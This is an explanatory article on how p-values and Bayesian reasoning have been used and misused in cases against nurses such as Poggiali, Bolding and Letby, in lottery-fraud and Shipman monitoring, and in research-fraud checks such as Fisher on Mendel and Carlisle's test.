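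The regression cannot support such a strong conclusion. Only patients who died could count as having died in her presence, so this factor predicts those deaths perfectly. Regression cannot reliably estimate the effect of such a factor, which is why the estimate was about 20 with a standard error of 313. Because the factor accounts for every death in her presence, the estimate for her shifts comes almost entirely from comparing survivors with patients who died while she was away. That comparison favours her, and patients who live longer also have time to overlap with more of her shifts.

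Neither the regression nor the prosecution's table therefore shows whether Poggiali caused any deaths. To test this, statisticians would have needed to compare the risk of death hour by hour among equally ill patients, with and without her on duty.

### A slip in the defence's own example

Dotto and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to show how little a high death rate proves. They assume that the evidence has a probability of 0.99 if Poggiali is guilty and 0.001 if she is innocent, which makes the likelihood ratio 990. With a prior probability of guilt of 1 in a million, they correctly calculate that the posterior probability is 0.1%.

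They then try a prior of 2% and report a posterior of 2.08%, which they take as proof that the evidence hardly changes the answer. This is a mistake. The calculation should be

(0.02 × 0.99) / (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.0198 / 0.02078 = 95.3%

The 2.08% is the denominator of this fraction, the overall probability of the evidence. The error is in both the preprint and the journal version, Dotto, Gill and Mortera's *Statistical analyses in the case of an Italian nurse* (2021).

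A likelihood ratio of 990 is strong evidence, and with a prior of 1 in a million it fails to show guilt only because that prior is so low. The defence's argument therefore depended on how rare killer nurses are, although the 2.08% made it seem to depend on the death rates being weak evidence. The argument still holds after the correction, because a 2% prior would mean that about 5,600 of Italy's 280,000 nurses were killers. But a court with good independent reasons to suspect Poggiali could not have dismissed the death rates as uninformative.

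### Five years of rulings in Italy

The Italian courts disagreed about Poggiali for more than five years:

- **March 2016:** A court in Ravenna sentenced her to life imprisonment for murdering Calderoni. The judge praised the prosecution's technical report and said that the defence's statisticians had stuck to theoretical issues.
- **July 2017:** An appeal court in Bologna acquitted her and found that Calderoni had died of natural causes. She had spent 1,003 days in prison.
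- **2018 to 2020:** Italy's Supreme Court annulled the acquittal. A second appeal court acquitted her in 2019, and the Supreme Court ordered another new trial in 2020.
- **December 2020:** At a separate trial, a court sentenced her to 30 years for murdering Massimo Montanari, a 95-year-old patient who had once employed her partner.
- **October 2021:** The Bologna appeal court acquitted her of both murders.

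Dotto and colleagues say that the main evidence in the Montanari trial was entirely statistical, although the prosecution also cited an argument between Poggiali and Montanari five years before his death. The Calderoni case also involved a measurement of potassium in the fluid of the eye, which Tagliaro had compared with a single predicted value. Dotto and colleagues calculated that 95% of measurements taken 56 hours after death should fall between 9.7 and 21.8 millimoles per litre. Calderoni's was 19, so it was not unusual.

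### Jane Bolding and the missing link

Bolding worked in the intensive care unit of a hospital in Maryland. Green and colleagues report that she was the primary nurse for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in a comparable period. Epidemiologists from the US Centers for Disease Control calculated that her patients were 47.5 times as likely to have a cardiac arrest as other nurses' patients. One of them, Jeffrey Sacks, testified at her trial in 1988 that the probability of so many arrests happening by chance was "about one in 100 trillion".

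Prosecutors accused Bolding of killing three patients and trying to kill two others with potassium chloride. They had little evidence beyond the statistics. Bolding had reportedly confessed to two killings during a 23-hour interrogation, but she later withdrew the confession, and a judge excluded it because the police had obtained it by illegal coercion. Nobody testified to seeing her inject a patient with the drug. The patients had high potassium levels, but doctors could not tell whether poisoning caused the deaths.

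The judge, who heard the case without a jury, acquitted her. He said the state had at most "placed [Bolding] at the scene of the offenses", and that the statistics "failed to supply the missing link" between her and a crime.

The judge objected to the second false step, from "not chance" to "misconduct". The first step matters much less with a p-value this small. If the calculation was sound, Sellke and colleagues' formula would allow a likelihood ratio of about 1 trillion, enough to make guilt far more probable than chance even with a prior of 1 in 2 million. But the p-value could not help the judge choose between murder and the defence's other explanations for the cardiac arrests, so he could acquit her without disputing the calculation.

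### Lucy Letby and a chart without a probability

Letby was a nurse on the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. Her jury saw a chart that listed suspicious events and marked which nurses had been on duty during each. According to *Critique of "Use of roster charts in the investigation and prosecution* (2026), the chart covered 38 nurses and 25 events, and Letby was present at all 25.

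Although the chart gave no p-value, people who see it can easily estimate a rough one. They notice that one column is full and the others are mostly empty, think this would be very unlikely to happen by chance, and conclude that chance was not the cause. The reasoning is the same as in the de Berk case, but here nobody states the number or the assumptions behind it, so an opposing expert has no calculation to check.

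The main assumption is that the events were chosen without regard to who was on duty. Suppose a ward has 100 collapses, all natural, and one nurse works a quarter of the shifts. The nurse will be present at about 25 of the collapses. If investigators suspect this nurse and label only those 25 as suspicious, their chart will show the nurse present at every suspicious event. Someone who took the chart at face value would put the probability of that record at (1/4)²⁵, or about 1 in a quadrillion.

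The statistician John O'Quigley argues that investigators could have drawn up a similar chart for any other nurse who worked many shifts, if suspicion of that nurse had influenced which events they called suspicious. He bases this on how many of the 25 events each other nurse attended. According to the *Critique*, investigators had 61 candidate events, and hospital consultants who already suspected Letby presumably chose which to include, with some revisions afterward. Nobody has published the chart for all 61.

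The prosecution argued that Letby had been present at every event she was accused of causing, and that these were the only truly suspicious events. The first claim adds little, since prosecutors would not have charged her over an event that happened in her absence. The second claim matters more. Her presence at all 25 events would be powerful evidence if doctors who did not know the rota had picked out the same events, but it would mostly reflect the doctors' choice if they picked events partly because she was there.

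Supporters of the convictions reply that the chart was only one part of the case. Medical experts testified about how individual babies had come to harm, and the jury also heard about blood tests that the prosecution linked to insulin poisoning and notes found in Letby's home. Nor did the jurors convict on every event in the chart. At the first trial, they acquitted her on two charges and could not agree on six others. The reply is fair but incomplete, because the medical evidence is also disputed, and criticism of the chart cannot show whether that evidence is sound.

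### How unusual were the deaths at Chester?

For the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into events at the hospital, the statistician David Spiegelhalter examined the separate question of whether the unit had more deaths than chance would explain. The unit recorded 1, 3, 3, 2 and 3 deaths in the years from 2010 to 2014, then 8 in 2015 and 5 in the first half of 2016. *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2025) puts the probability of 8 or more deaths in 2015 at 0.008 if the underlying rate had not changed, and at 0.02 if the normal rate was 3 a year.

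Either result would usually trigger an alert in a monitoring system. But the United Kingdom has about 150 neonatal units, so chance alone would produce between one and three such alerts every year. In 2015 the unit had the highest death rate among those of similar size, but Spiegelhalter did not consider it a clear outlier. The national figures, which count babies by where they were born, recorded 9 deaths for its hospital and 8 for another with about as many births.

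He also describes a pilot system for monitoring family doctors, which would have flagged 12 of them between 1993 and 1998. One was the murderer Harold Shipman. The other 11 may have worked in retirement communities, where a caring doctor signs many death certificates. Spiegelhalter thinks an alert should lead to a closer look at the deaths but cannot establish their cause.

His figures show that the rise in deaths was not so extreme that only murder could explain it. They cover the whole unit and would be the same whoever had been on duty, so they neither support nor undermine the medical evidence about any one baby.

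### Where the Letby case stands in December 2026

Letby is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. The BBC's *Lucy Letby inquiry report publication pushed back* (2025) reports that she lost two attempts to challenge her convictions at the Court of Appeal in 2024.

The Thirlwall Inquiry published its findings, *The Report*, on 15 September 2026. Its chair found a "complete failure" to protect the babies, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* (2026). The inquiry did not retry Letby, and a speaker in a parliamentary debate that July, whose remarks appear in Westminster Brief, complained that every question in its terms of reference assumed that she was guilty. It also did not set out to examine the use of statistics in court. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS statement on the statistical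 aspects of the Lucy Letby case* at first said that it would, but the Society later corrected this.

The Criminal Cases Review Commission investigates possible miscarriages of justice and can refer Lucy Letby's convictions back to the Court of Appeal. In July 2026 it directed London's Metropolitan Police to make enquiries for its review, and the police opened a formal investigation on 21 August. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence at the trial. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that in November Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review over another prosecution expert, Peter Hindmarsh, citing reported concerns about clinical safety and an alleged failure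 to disclose them. The commission's review and the police investigation are continuing.

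## If chance is ruled out, does misconduct follow?

Ruling out chance does not establish misconduct. To calculate a p-value, an expert assumes that every patient faced the ordinary risk, that one death had no effect on another, that the records are correct, and that whoever counted the deaths ignored who was on duty. A tiny p-value is a reason to doubt that all of these assumptions are true, but it does not show which one is false. Misconduct by the accused would break the first assumption, but so would sicker patients, a harmful drug or another employee's negligence. A mistake in the records or a biased count would break one of the others.

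A common alternative explanation to misconduct is a confounder, a factor linked both to the accused person's presence and to the bad outcome. Green and colleagues describe a case at Alder Hey Children's Hospital in Liverpool, where five children with cystic fibrosis needed surgery for a bowel obstruction between July and September 1993. Someone could have blamed the hospital's doctors, but all five children had switched to high-strength enzyme capsules 12 to 15 months earlier. Researchers therefore compared 14 patients who had the condition with 56 similar patients who did not. Patients treated at Alder Hey had about twice the risk, with a p-value of 0.04. When the researchers allowed for the capsules, the p-value rose to between 0.3 and 0.8, so there was no longer good evidence against the hospital.

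Faulty records can also make an innocent person look guilty. Gill and colleagues report that in the de Berk case, some events were assigned to the wrong shift, and one incident initially counted against her happened while she was on holiday.

Henk Elffers, who calculated the figure of 1 in 342 million, gave the Dutch court three alternatives to murder: de Berk might be a bad nurse, she might have had harder shifts than her colleagues, or someone might have set her up. The judges gave reasons for rejecting the first two and ignored the third, which her lawyers had not raised either. They also asked de Berk why so many of her patients had died, and she could not explain it. But an innocent nurse may have no way of knowing. According to Gill and colleagues, only a few top managers knew about the policy change that had probably brought sicker babies to her ward.

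### What happens when chance drops out

Ruling out chance is not enough to establish murder, because the deaths may have been caused by a confounder. By Bayes' rule, the odds between murder and a confounder depend on their prior odds and on how probable the deaths are under each, not on how probable the deaths are by chance. If the probability of the deaths by chance turns out to be a thousand times smaller, both murder and the confounder become more likely, but the odds between them stay the same.

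Gill and colleagues' imaginary hospital, where a cluster of deaths could come from a killer, an unnoticed change or chance, shows how much this can matter. They built it as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to their effects. A killer and an unnoticed change both have arrows leading to the cluster, but only the killer has one leading to hard evidence that the nurse murdered a particular patient. The network gives these probabilities:

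| Evidence so far | Killer | Unnoticed change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | 1% |
| A cluster | 0.9% | 90% |
| A cluster and hard evidence | 90% | 10% |
| A cluster, but a search finds no hard evidence | 0.009% | 91% |

Given only the cluster, the probability that chance explains it is still about 9%. Even if a smaller p-value ruled out chance completely, the probability of a killer would rise only from 0.90% to 0.99%. If we instead ignored unnoticed changes and considered only chance and murder, the same cluster would put the probability of a killer at 9%, ten times the correct figure.

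The 90% in the third row depends on how often a search would find hard evidence against an innocent nurse. Gill and colleagues define hard evidence as evidence that would convict the nurse of that one murder on its own, yet they assume that a search would find it against 1 innocent nurse in 1,000, which seems high. The probability that the nurse is a killer would be 99.9% if the figure were 1 in 100,000, and 47% if it were 1 in 100. Gill and colleagues warn that the network is "not a serious model for any specific case", partly because real investigators gather evidence in many stages.

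### How small biases produce a tiny p-value

Sometimes investigators appear to have ruled out chance only because of how they counted. They have to decide which deaths are suspicious and whether the suspect had access to each patient, and both decisions can be biased.

Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which forensic pathologists judged a child's death from autopsy findings. The pathologists were more likely to call it homicide if told that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if told that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Critics replied that pathologists should consider such information, which may be reasonable when they fill in a death certificate. But if a pathologist calls a death suspicious partly because a suspected nurse was on duty, prosecutors cannot fairly use the number of suspicious deaths as further evidence against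 the nurse.

In the first of two invented examples from Green and colleagues, a ward treats 1,000 patients a year, and deaths rise from 100 to 200 in the year after a new nurse arrives. The nurse is innocent, and the rise has another cause, such as sicker patients or staff cuts. A fair investigator would call 10% of the deaths suspicious in each year, but a biased one calls 5% suspicious in the year before the nurse arrived and 15% in the year after.

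| | Fair count | Biased count |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious deaths in the year before | 10 | 5 |
| Suspicious deaths in the year after | 20 | 30 |
| Increase | 2 times | 6 times |
| p-value, comparing the share of deaths called suspicious | 0.59 | 0.007 |
| p-value, comparing suspicious deaths per patient | 0.05 | 0.00001 |

The first row of p-values comes from Green and colleagues. A prosecutor would be more likely to compare suspicious deaths per patient, as in the last row, because the "6 times" figure comes from that comparison. With the biased count, it gives a p-value of about 1 in 100,000 for a nurse who has done nothing wrong.

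In the second example, the nurse works 15 of 45 shifts, mostly in the morning, when more patients die. The investigators' bias affects only four deaths. They add two to the nurse's shifts and leave out two that happened in other shifts.

| | Shifts | Suspicious deaths, fair count | Suspicious deaths, biased count |
|---|---|---|---|
| On duty, morning | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| On duty, other times | 7 | 3 | 4 |
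| Off duty, morning | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Off duty, other times | 28 | 4 | 3 |
| **p-value, allowing for time of day** | | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| **p-value, ignoring time of day** | | 0.017 | 0.0007 |

The biased count alone takes the p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and so does ignoring the time of day. Together, the two mistakes make the p-value more than 500 times smaller.

The example works only with the shift numbers in the table, which Green and colleagues used in their calculation. In their text, the nurse instead works 2 shifts outside the morning. If the ward had three shifts a day for 15 days, the nurse would then have been off duty for 7 mornings. With those numbers, even the fair count would give a p-value of about 0.004 after allowing for the time of day.

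Bias about who had access to a patient can add to bias about which deaths are suspicious. Suppose an innocent nurse works half of all shifts, and investigators end up with a list of 100 deaths. A fair list would have about 50 from the nurse's shifts. If doctors are 1.5 times as likely to call a death suspicious when this nurse was on duty, the number rises to about 60, with a p-value of 0.03. If investigators are also 1.5 times as likely to decide that this nurse could have reached the patient as they are for a colleague, the number rises to about 69, with a p-value of about 1 in 11,000.

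The investigation of Ben Geen may have suffered from this kind of bias. Geen was a nurse at Horton General Hospital in Banbury, England, and a jury convicted him of murdering two patients and seriously harming 15 others between December 2003 and February 2004. Gill and colleagues, one of whom worked for Geen's defence, report that hospital staff had access to 4,000 patient records but looked only at events during his shifts, so nobody could say whether patients collapsed more often when he was there.

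Even the monthly totals are in doubt. For December 2003, the head nurse's chart showed 7 emergency patients who went to critical care after their heart or breathing stopped or their blood sugar collapsed. An official inquiry reported 6, and the hospital's archived data show 4, the same as in the previous December. Two defence experts wanted to explain why the pattern needed a proper statistical comparison, but the judge dismissed their evidence as common sense and did not let them testify.

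The prosecution also had evidence that did not depend on these counts. When police met Geen at the hospital, he had a syringe containing a muscle relaxant in his pocket, and samples from one patient contained traces of the same kind of drug. Gill and colleagues think both have innocent explanations. By 2022, attempts to reopen the case had failed.

### Drawing the target after the shots

Investigators make a mistake if they search for an unusual nurse, ward or month and then calculate a p-value as if they had chosen that nurse, ward or month in advance. They are like a man who fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around the tightest group of holes and claims to be an expert marksman. This is a form of multiple testing, in which running many tests or checking many people produces some small p-values by chance.

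Green and colleagues illustrate the problem with 1,000 events scattered at random over a year. The chance that 8 or more fall on one particular day is less than 1%, but the chance that at least one day has 8 or more is over 93%.

If the null hypothesis is true and investigators run m independent tests, the probability that at least one gives a p-value of p or smaller is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Earlier, a nurse with 8 deaths instead of the expected 2 had a p-value of 0.0011. If every nurse has 2 expected deaths in each period, the formula gives these results:

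| What investigators could have searched | Tests | Probability of at least one result this extreme |
|---|---|---|
| One nurse, chosen in advance | 1 | 0.11% |
| 30 nurses on one ward | 30 | 3.2% |
| 30 nurses on each of 10 wards | 300 | 28% |
| The same 300 nurses in each of 5 years | 1,500 | 81% |

Nurses who work the same shifts are present at the same deaths, so real tests are not fully independent and the true probabilities would be somewhat different. Multiplying the p-value by the number of tests is a simpler correction that works even when the tests are not independent, and it gives an upper limit on the probability of a false alarm. Elffers used this correction when he multiplied by 27. To keep the probability of any false alarm below 5% across 1,500 tests, investigators would need a threshold of about 1 in 30,000.

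Deciding what to count as a test is difficult. Investigators may have considered several definitions of an incident or several starting dates without recording them, and a different hospital could have raised the alarm instead. In *Probability, Justice, and the Risk of Wrongful Conviction*, the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal (2014) calls this the "Out Of How Many" principle and adds that it might not apply if the person was already under suspicion for another reason. If police investigate a nurse over a forged will and only then count the deaths, they have tested one nurse, so they do not need to correct for all the others.

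The correction also depends on how the expert presents the evidence. A prior of 1 in 100,000 already accounts for the many innocent nurses who could have had a bad year, so a court that starts from such a prior should not also reduce the likelihood ratio because there are many nurses. That would count the same fact twice. But a prior for nurses does not correct for choosing the dates or definitions that make one nurse look worst.

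### The Ontario lottery

Statistics can also lead investigators to real wrongdoing. In July 2001 Bob Edmonds, an elderly man from small-town Ontario, asked a convenience store clerk to check two lottery tickets. She gave him the free ticket he had won with one but didn't tell him that the other had won $250,000, and later claimed that prize herself. Rosenthal (2013), in *Statistics and the Ontario Lottery Retailer Scandal*, describes how Edmonds fought for three and a half years before the Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation agreed to pay him $200,000, on condition that he keep the case confidential.

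Journalists at the broadcaster CBC wondered whether there were more such cases, and asked Rosenthal to examine the lottery's records. Between 1999 and 2006, people in Ontario won 5,713 prizes of $50,000 or more. About 200 of the winners worked in shops that sold tickets. Rosenthal estimated how many prizes these sellers should have won honestly by working out their share of all the money spent on tickets:

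- **Sellers:** up to 60,000, a figure from a lottery executive's testimony in another case.
- **Spending:** about 1.5 times as much per person as the average adult, from a CBC survey of shop workers.
- **Adults in Ontario:** about 8.9 million.

This gives 5,713 × 60,000 × 1.5 / 8,900,000, or about 57 expected prizes. Under the Poisson model, the probability of 200 or more is less than 1 in 10^48. The lottery corporation disputed the analysis, but even its own highest figures, 101,000 sellers who spent 1.9 times the average, gave 123 expected prizes and a p-value below 1 in 7 billion.

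The most obvious innocent explanation was that sellers bought more tickets than other people. Rosenthal's calculation already allowed for this. For 200 prizes to be normal, 60,000 sellers would have had to spend about 5.2 times the average, but three separate surveys put the figure between 1.5 and 1.9. Rosenthal later found the same pattern in Nova Scotia, where shop owners had won 22 of 448 major prizes and he would have expected just over one. Because these data were new, he could not have chosen his hypothesis to fit them.

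The p-value still did not prove that any individual seller had cheated. If 57 of the 200 wins were honest, a seller picked at random from the winners would be about 72% likely to have cheated. With the lottery's own figures, the probability would be only 39%. Investigators had to find out who had bought each ticket.

The province's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, took up the case. In the Ombudsman of Ontario's *Edited transcript of press conference by Ombudsman André Marin* (2007), Marin reports that his office took 90 days to piece together five cases, totaling about $15 million, in which sellers had lied about their jobs or where they got their tickets. The records were too sparse to show how much more fraud there had been. CTV News' *Ont. ombudsman gives OLG extension on insider wins* reports that a later audit by the accounting firm Deloitte put insiders' total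 winnings between 1995 and 2008 at $198 million, which includes honest wins. Rosenthal reports that the scandal led to several criminal charges, jail time and more than $20 million in payouts.

### Harold Shipman and 11 other doctors

After Harold Shipman's conviction, the public inquiry into his crimes commissioned researchers at Imperial College London to test whether routine monitoring of death rates could have caught him. Thomas (2003) describes their system in *Could maths have caught Shipman?*. They gave each doctor a yearly score comparing the number of patients who died with the number expected. After adjusting for patients' ages and for normal variation, they expected ordinary doctors' scores to average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. They then added up each doctor's yearly scores, and the system raised an alarm if the total crossed a threshold.

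In the early 1990s Shipman had about 10 more deaths a year than expected, which gave him a score of 1.7. About 1 ordinary doctor in 22 would score that high in any single year. But four such years in a row would total 6.8, and chance would produce a sum that high only about 1 time in 3,000. By 1998 he had nearly 40 extra deaths, and his score for that year was 6.6.

Adding up the years also flags innocent doctors whose patients are always unusually ill. The threshold that flagged Shipman also flagged 11 others. The researchers thought these were almost certainly false alarms, caused by something like a local cancer hospice or poor data. The health authorities received the doctors' names so they could check. If the researchers were right, only 1 of the 12 flagged doctors, about 8%, was a killer.

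That is a good result for a system for deciding when to open an inquiry. Health authorities would have had to review the records of 12 doctors to find a serial killer, and a careful review need not do the other 11 much harm. A court that treated the alarm as proof would have convicted 11 innocent doctors along with Shipman. The researchers recommended using an alarm as "a starting point for an audit and learning opportunity, rather than recrimination".

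To close an inquiry, investigators need evidence that the rival explanations cannot easily account for. Both a murderer and a hospice can produce a high death rate every year, so calculating the p-value more precisely will not help investigators tell them apart. A nearby hospice might have explained a death rate like Shipman's, but not the altered wills, the lethal doses of sedatives or the false records that made healthy patients look ill.

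## Do accusations of research fraud rest on the same mistake?

Some do, but the first false step, from a small p-value to "not chance", is less dangerous here than in a nurse's case. Fabricated research is far more common than murder by nurses, so the same p-value is stronger grounds for suspicion. The second false step, from "not chance" to "misconduct", causes more trouble, because selective reporting, mislabelled numbers and badly run experiments can all produce data that would almost never arise by chance.

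### Were Mendel's peas too good to be true?

Gregor Mendel, an Augustinian monk, published the pea-breeding experiments that founded genetics in 1866. His theory predicted simple ratios, such as three round seeds for every wrinkled one among the offspring of certain hybrids. Seventy years later the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose method of combining p-values came up in the de Berk case, argued that Mendel's counts matched these predictions too closely. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, used a chi-square goodness-of-fit test, which measures how far a set of counts is from a prediction. For each category, you square the difference between the actual and predicted counts and divide by the predicted count. You then add up the results. Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, while a 3:1 ratio predicts 5,493 and 1,831, so chi-square is

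19² / 5,493 + 19² / 1,831 = 0.26

If the theory is right, chance produces an average chi-square of 1 for a comparison like this. Scientists usually look for large values, which suggest that a theory is wrong, but Fisher was interested in small ones. He added up the values for all of Mendel's experiments, which contained the equivalent of 84 independent comparisons, so the total should have been about 84.

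| Experiments | Average chi-square by chance | Mendel's chi-square | Probability of a fit at least this close |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait, 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| One trait, 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.2 | 0.26 |
| Two traits | 8 | 2.8 | 0.06 |
| Egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.7 | 0.0013 |
| Three traits | 26 | 15.3 | 0.05 |
| Variation between plants | 20 | 12.5 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **84** | **41.6** | **0.00007** |

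Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, checked the total by simulating the experiments a million times. They put the probability of such a close fit at about 2 in 100,000, which meant Fisher had slightly understated his case.

Fisher also noticed that some of the counts fitted the wrong prediction. To find out whether a plant was a hybrid, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and classed it as pure if all ten showed the dominant trait. But a hybrid has a (3/4)¹⁰, or 5.6%, chance of producing ten such offspring, so Mendel should have missed some hybrids. His theory predicted 400 hybrids among 600 plants, but with this error he should have counted about 378. He reported 399. The three-trait experiment had a similar excess, and Fisher put the probability of both together at 1 in 444.

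Fisher concluded that someone had "falsified" the data of most of Mendel's experiments, possibly an assistant "who knew too well what was expected". He did not transpose the conditional, because he never presented the probability he calculated as the probability that the data were honest. He considered an innocent explanation, that people sorting deformed or discoloured seeds tend to classify the doubtful ones as the theory predicts. He rejected it as a full explanation because the fit was also too close in experiments that involved classifying whole plants. But his calculation assumed that Mendel had published all his results, or a random selection of them.

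Pires and Branco drop that assumption. In their model, Mendel repeated any experiment whose p-value was below some threshold and reported only the better of the two results. If the threshold is 0.2, a reported p-value is below 0.2 only when both attempts were, which happens 4% of the time (0.2²) instead of 20%. Mendel's data contain 5 p-values below 0.2 among 84 comparisons, where we would expect about 17 if he had reported everything and about 3 under the model.

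A threshold of 0.2 fits the data best, and it raises the probability of a total fit as close as Mendel's to about 34%. But that probability is 1.4% at a threshold of 0.09 and 88% at 0.36, the two ends of the threshold's 90% confidence interval.

Mendel's paper partly supports the model. He wrote that he repeated an experiment on pod colour because its result, 60 to 40, was the furthest from the 2:1 ratio he expected. The second attempt gave 65 to 35. He published both results, so this is evidence that he repeated disappointing experiments, but not that he hid them. He also mentioned several other experiments without giving their numbers.

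Pires and Branco chose the threshold to suit the data they wanted to explain, which makes the model's good fit less impressive. They also treated 2:1 as the correct prediction throughout, so they did not answer Fisher's point about the missed hybrids. Their model does show that a scientist could obtain a fit like Mendel's without inventing data. Hiding the worse results would still be bad practice by modern standards, but it is different from fabrication.

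### Carlisle's test and the Fujii papers

The British anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a similar test for clinical trials. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random, then usually report each group's average age, weight and other characteristics at the start of the trial. If they randomised properly, only chance can make the groups differ, and every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Carlisle calculates a p-value for each characteristic and combines them into one for the whole trial. A result very close to one end of the scale means that the groups were suspiciously alike, and one very close to the other end means that they were suspiciously different.

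People who invent data may make the groups too alike. Fisher made the same point about Mendel, writing that most people underestimate how often chance produces large deviations.

Carlisle's best-known target was Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who studied nausea after surgery. According to Nautilus, other anaesthetists had called attention to Fujii's results in 2000, but few people listened. In 2012 Carlisle published an analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials. Of the 33 variables he checked, 28 had patterns that chance would rarely produce, and the probability of chance producing the most extreme was below 1 in 10³³. The method exaggerated some of these results. A later correction reduced the number of Fujii's trials with a p-value below 0.001 from 56 to 30, out of 158, where chance alone would probably produce none.

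Carlisle concluded only that the data should not "contribute to the evidence base". The finding of fraud came from an investigation by the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists. *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers* (Dyer, 2012) reports that the investigation found Fujii had faked 172 papers. Popular Science's *Japanese Anesthesiologist Completely Faked 172 Papers* (2012) adds that 126 of the studies were entirely fabricated, with invented patients. Fujii had listed some scientists as co-authors without consulting them, and their signatures were forged. The investigators found only 3 papers sound and could not reach a conclusion about another 37.

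### Five thousand trials

Carlisle's *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) extended the test to 5,087 trials from eight medical journals. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, about five trials would fail by chance even if every researcher were honest and the method perfect.

However, chance cannot explain most of what Carlisle found. Of the 5,015 trials that journals had not retracted, 82 were beyond a threshold of 1 in 10,000, where about one at most would be expected by chance. For 43 of them the probability was below 1 in 10¹⁵, and Carlisle concluded that some of the published figures could not be correct.

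Figures can be wrong without being invented. A common error is to confuse the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary, with the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in their average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. Suppose two groups of 100 patients have average ages of 50 and 51, with a standard deviation of 10 years. The p-value for the difference is about 0.5. If a paper labels the standard error of 1 year as a standard deviation, the p-value calculated from that figure is below 1 in 10 billion.

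Carlisle listed unintentional error among the possible causes, along with fraud, poor methods and two problems with the test's assumptions. First, some researchers deliberately balance their groups on characteristics such as age, which makes the groups more alike than simple randomisation would. Second, a patient's characteristics are often correlated. If chance puts more tall patients in one group, that group will probably be heavier too, but the test counts the differences in height and weight as independent evidence of a problem.

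In *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, Klang and Olsson (2026) measured how much correlation could matter. They applied Carlisle's method to 568 trials from all areas of medicine and counted those in the most extreme 5% at each end of the scale. They then repeated the calculation assuming that every pair of variables in a trial had the same correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

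| Assumed correlation | Groups too alike | Groups too different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 0 | 7.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% | 17.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% | 9.2% |

The overall excess disappears if the variables in a trial have a correlation of 0.8, although Klang and Olsson think it unlikely that all of them are so strongly related. Confusing standard deviations with standard errors could explain another part of the excess, 32 of the 149 extreme trials. Most of the excess was among groups that were too different, which is not the pattern Fisher expected from invented data.

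Critics have raised two other statistical objections. The first is that papers report rounded averages, so two groups with average ages of 50.6 and 51.4 look identical when rounded to whole years. The second is that the test assumes measurements follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is often untrue of characteristics such as age. Klang and Olsson cite simulations in which rounding distorted the p-values but departures from the bell curve had little effect. In their own sample, the number of decimal places made no significant difference.

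They recommend using the method to choose which trials to examine more closely and say that it cannot identify the cause of a problem. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* responds to a study of spine trials that found no sign of widespread fraud and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. The response likewise argues that a statistical check can reveal errors or improbable data, but only an investigation can show whether anyone committed fraud, so passing the check does not prove honesty either.

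### The Mediterranean diet trial

PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, had one of the most extreme results. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) puts its p-value below 1 in 10²¹. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, investigated and retracted the paper.

The problem was the randomisation. Researchers had put some people on the same diet as another member of their household without randomising them separately, and at one site they had assigned whole clinics to a diet instead of individual patients. People who live together or attend the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so the groups differed more than they would have if each person had been randomised individually. The team published a corrected analysis, which some commentators still considered flawed.

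Carlisle attributes all his earlier discoveries of false data to deceit, except PREDIMED. Anyone who had considered only chance and fabrication as explanations for PREDIMED's data would have been almost certain of fraud.

### Jens Förster's straight lines

In September 2012 someone at the University of Amsterdam accused Jens Förster, a social psychologist there, of scientific misconduct in three papers. Neuroskeptic (2014) explains the complaint in *On the "Suspicion of Scientific Misconduct by Jens Förster"*, a blog post for *Discover* magazine. In each experiment, Förster divided students into three groups and gave each group a different task, such as paying attention to the details of a picture or to the whole. He predicted that one group would then score low on a test of, for example, creativity, one would score high, and one would score in between. The three groups' average scores were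 almost perfectly evenly spaced.

*Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression Results in Scientific Integrity Studies* (Klaassen, 2014) gives the numbers for 12 studies in a 2012 paper by Förster and Markus Denzler. In one study, the three groups averaged 2.87, 3.83 and 4.79, so the middle average was exactly halfway between the other two. Each group had only 20 people, and their scores varied widely, so even if the true averages were evenly spaced, chance would typically have moved the middle one about 0.33 from the halfway point. In all 12 studies, the middle average was within 0.11 of that point.

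The complaint put the probability of such straight lines at 1 in 179 million, 1 in 128 million and 1 in 2.35 million for the three papers, and at 1 in 508 quintillion (508 followed by 18 zeros) for all three together. Multiplying the first three probabilities would give a result about 100 times smaller than the last, so the complaint did not simply repeat Elffers's mistake of multiplying p-values. It also assumed, in Förster's favour, that the true averages were evenly spaced.

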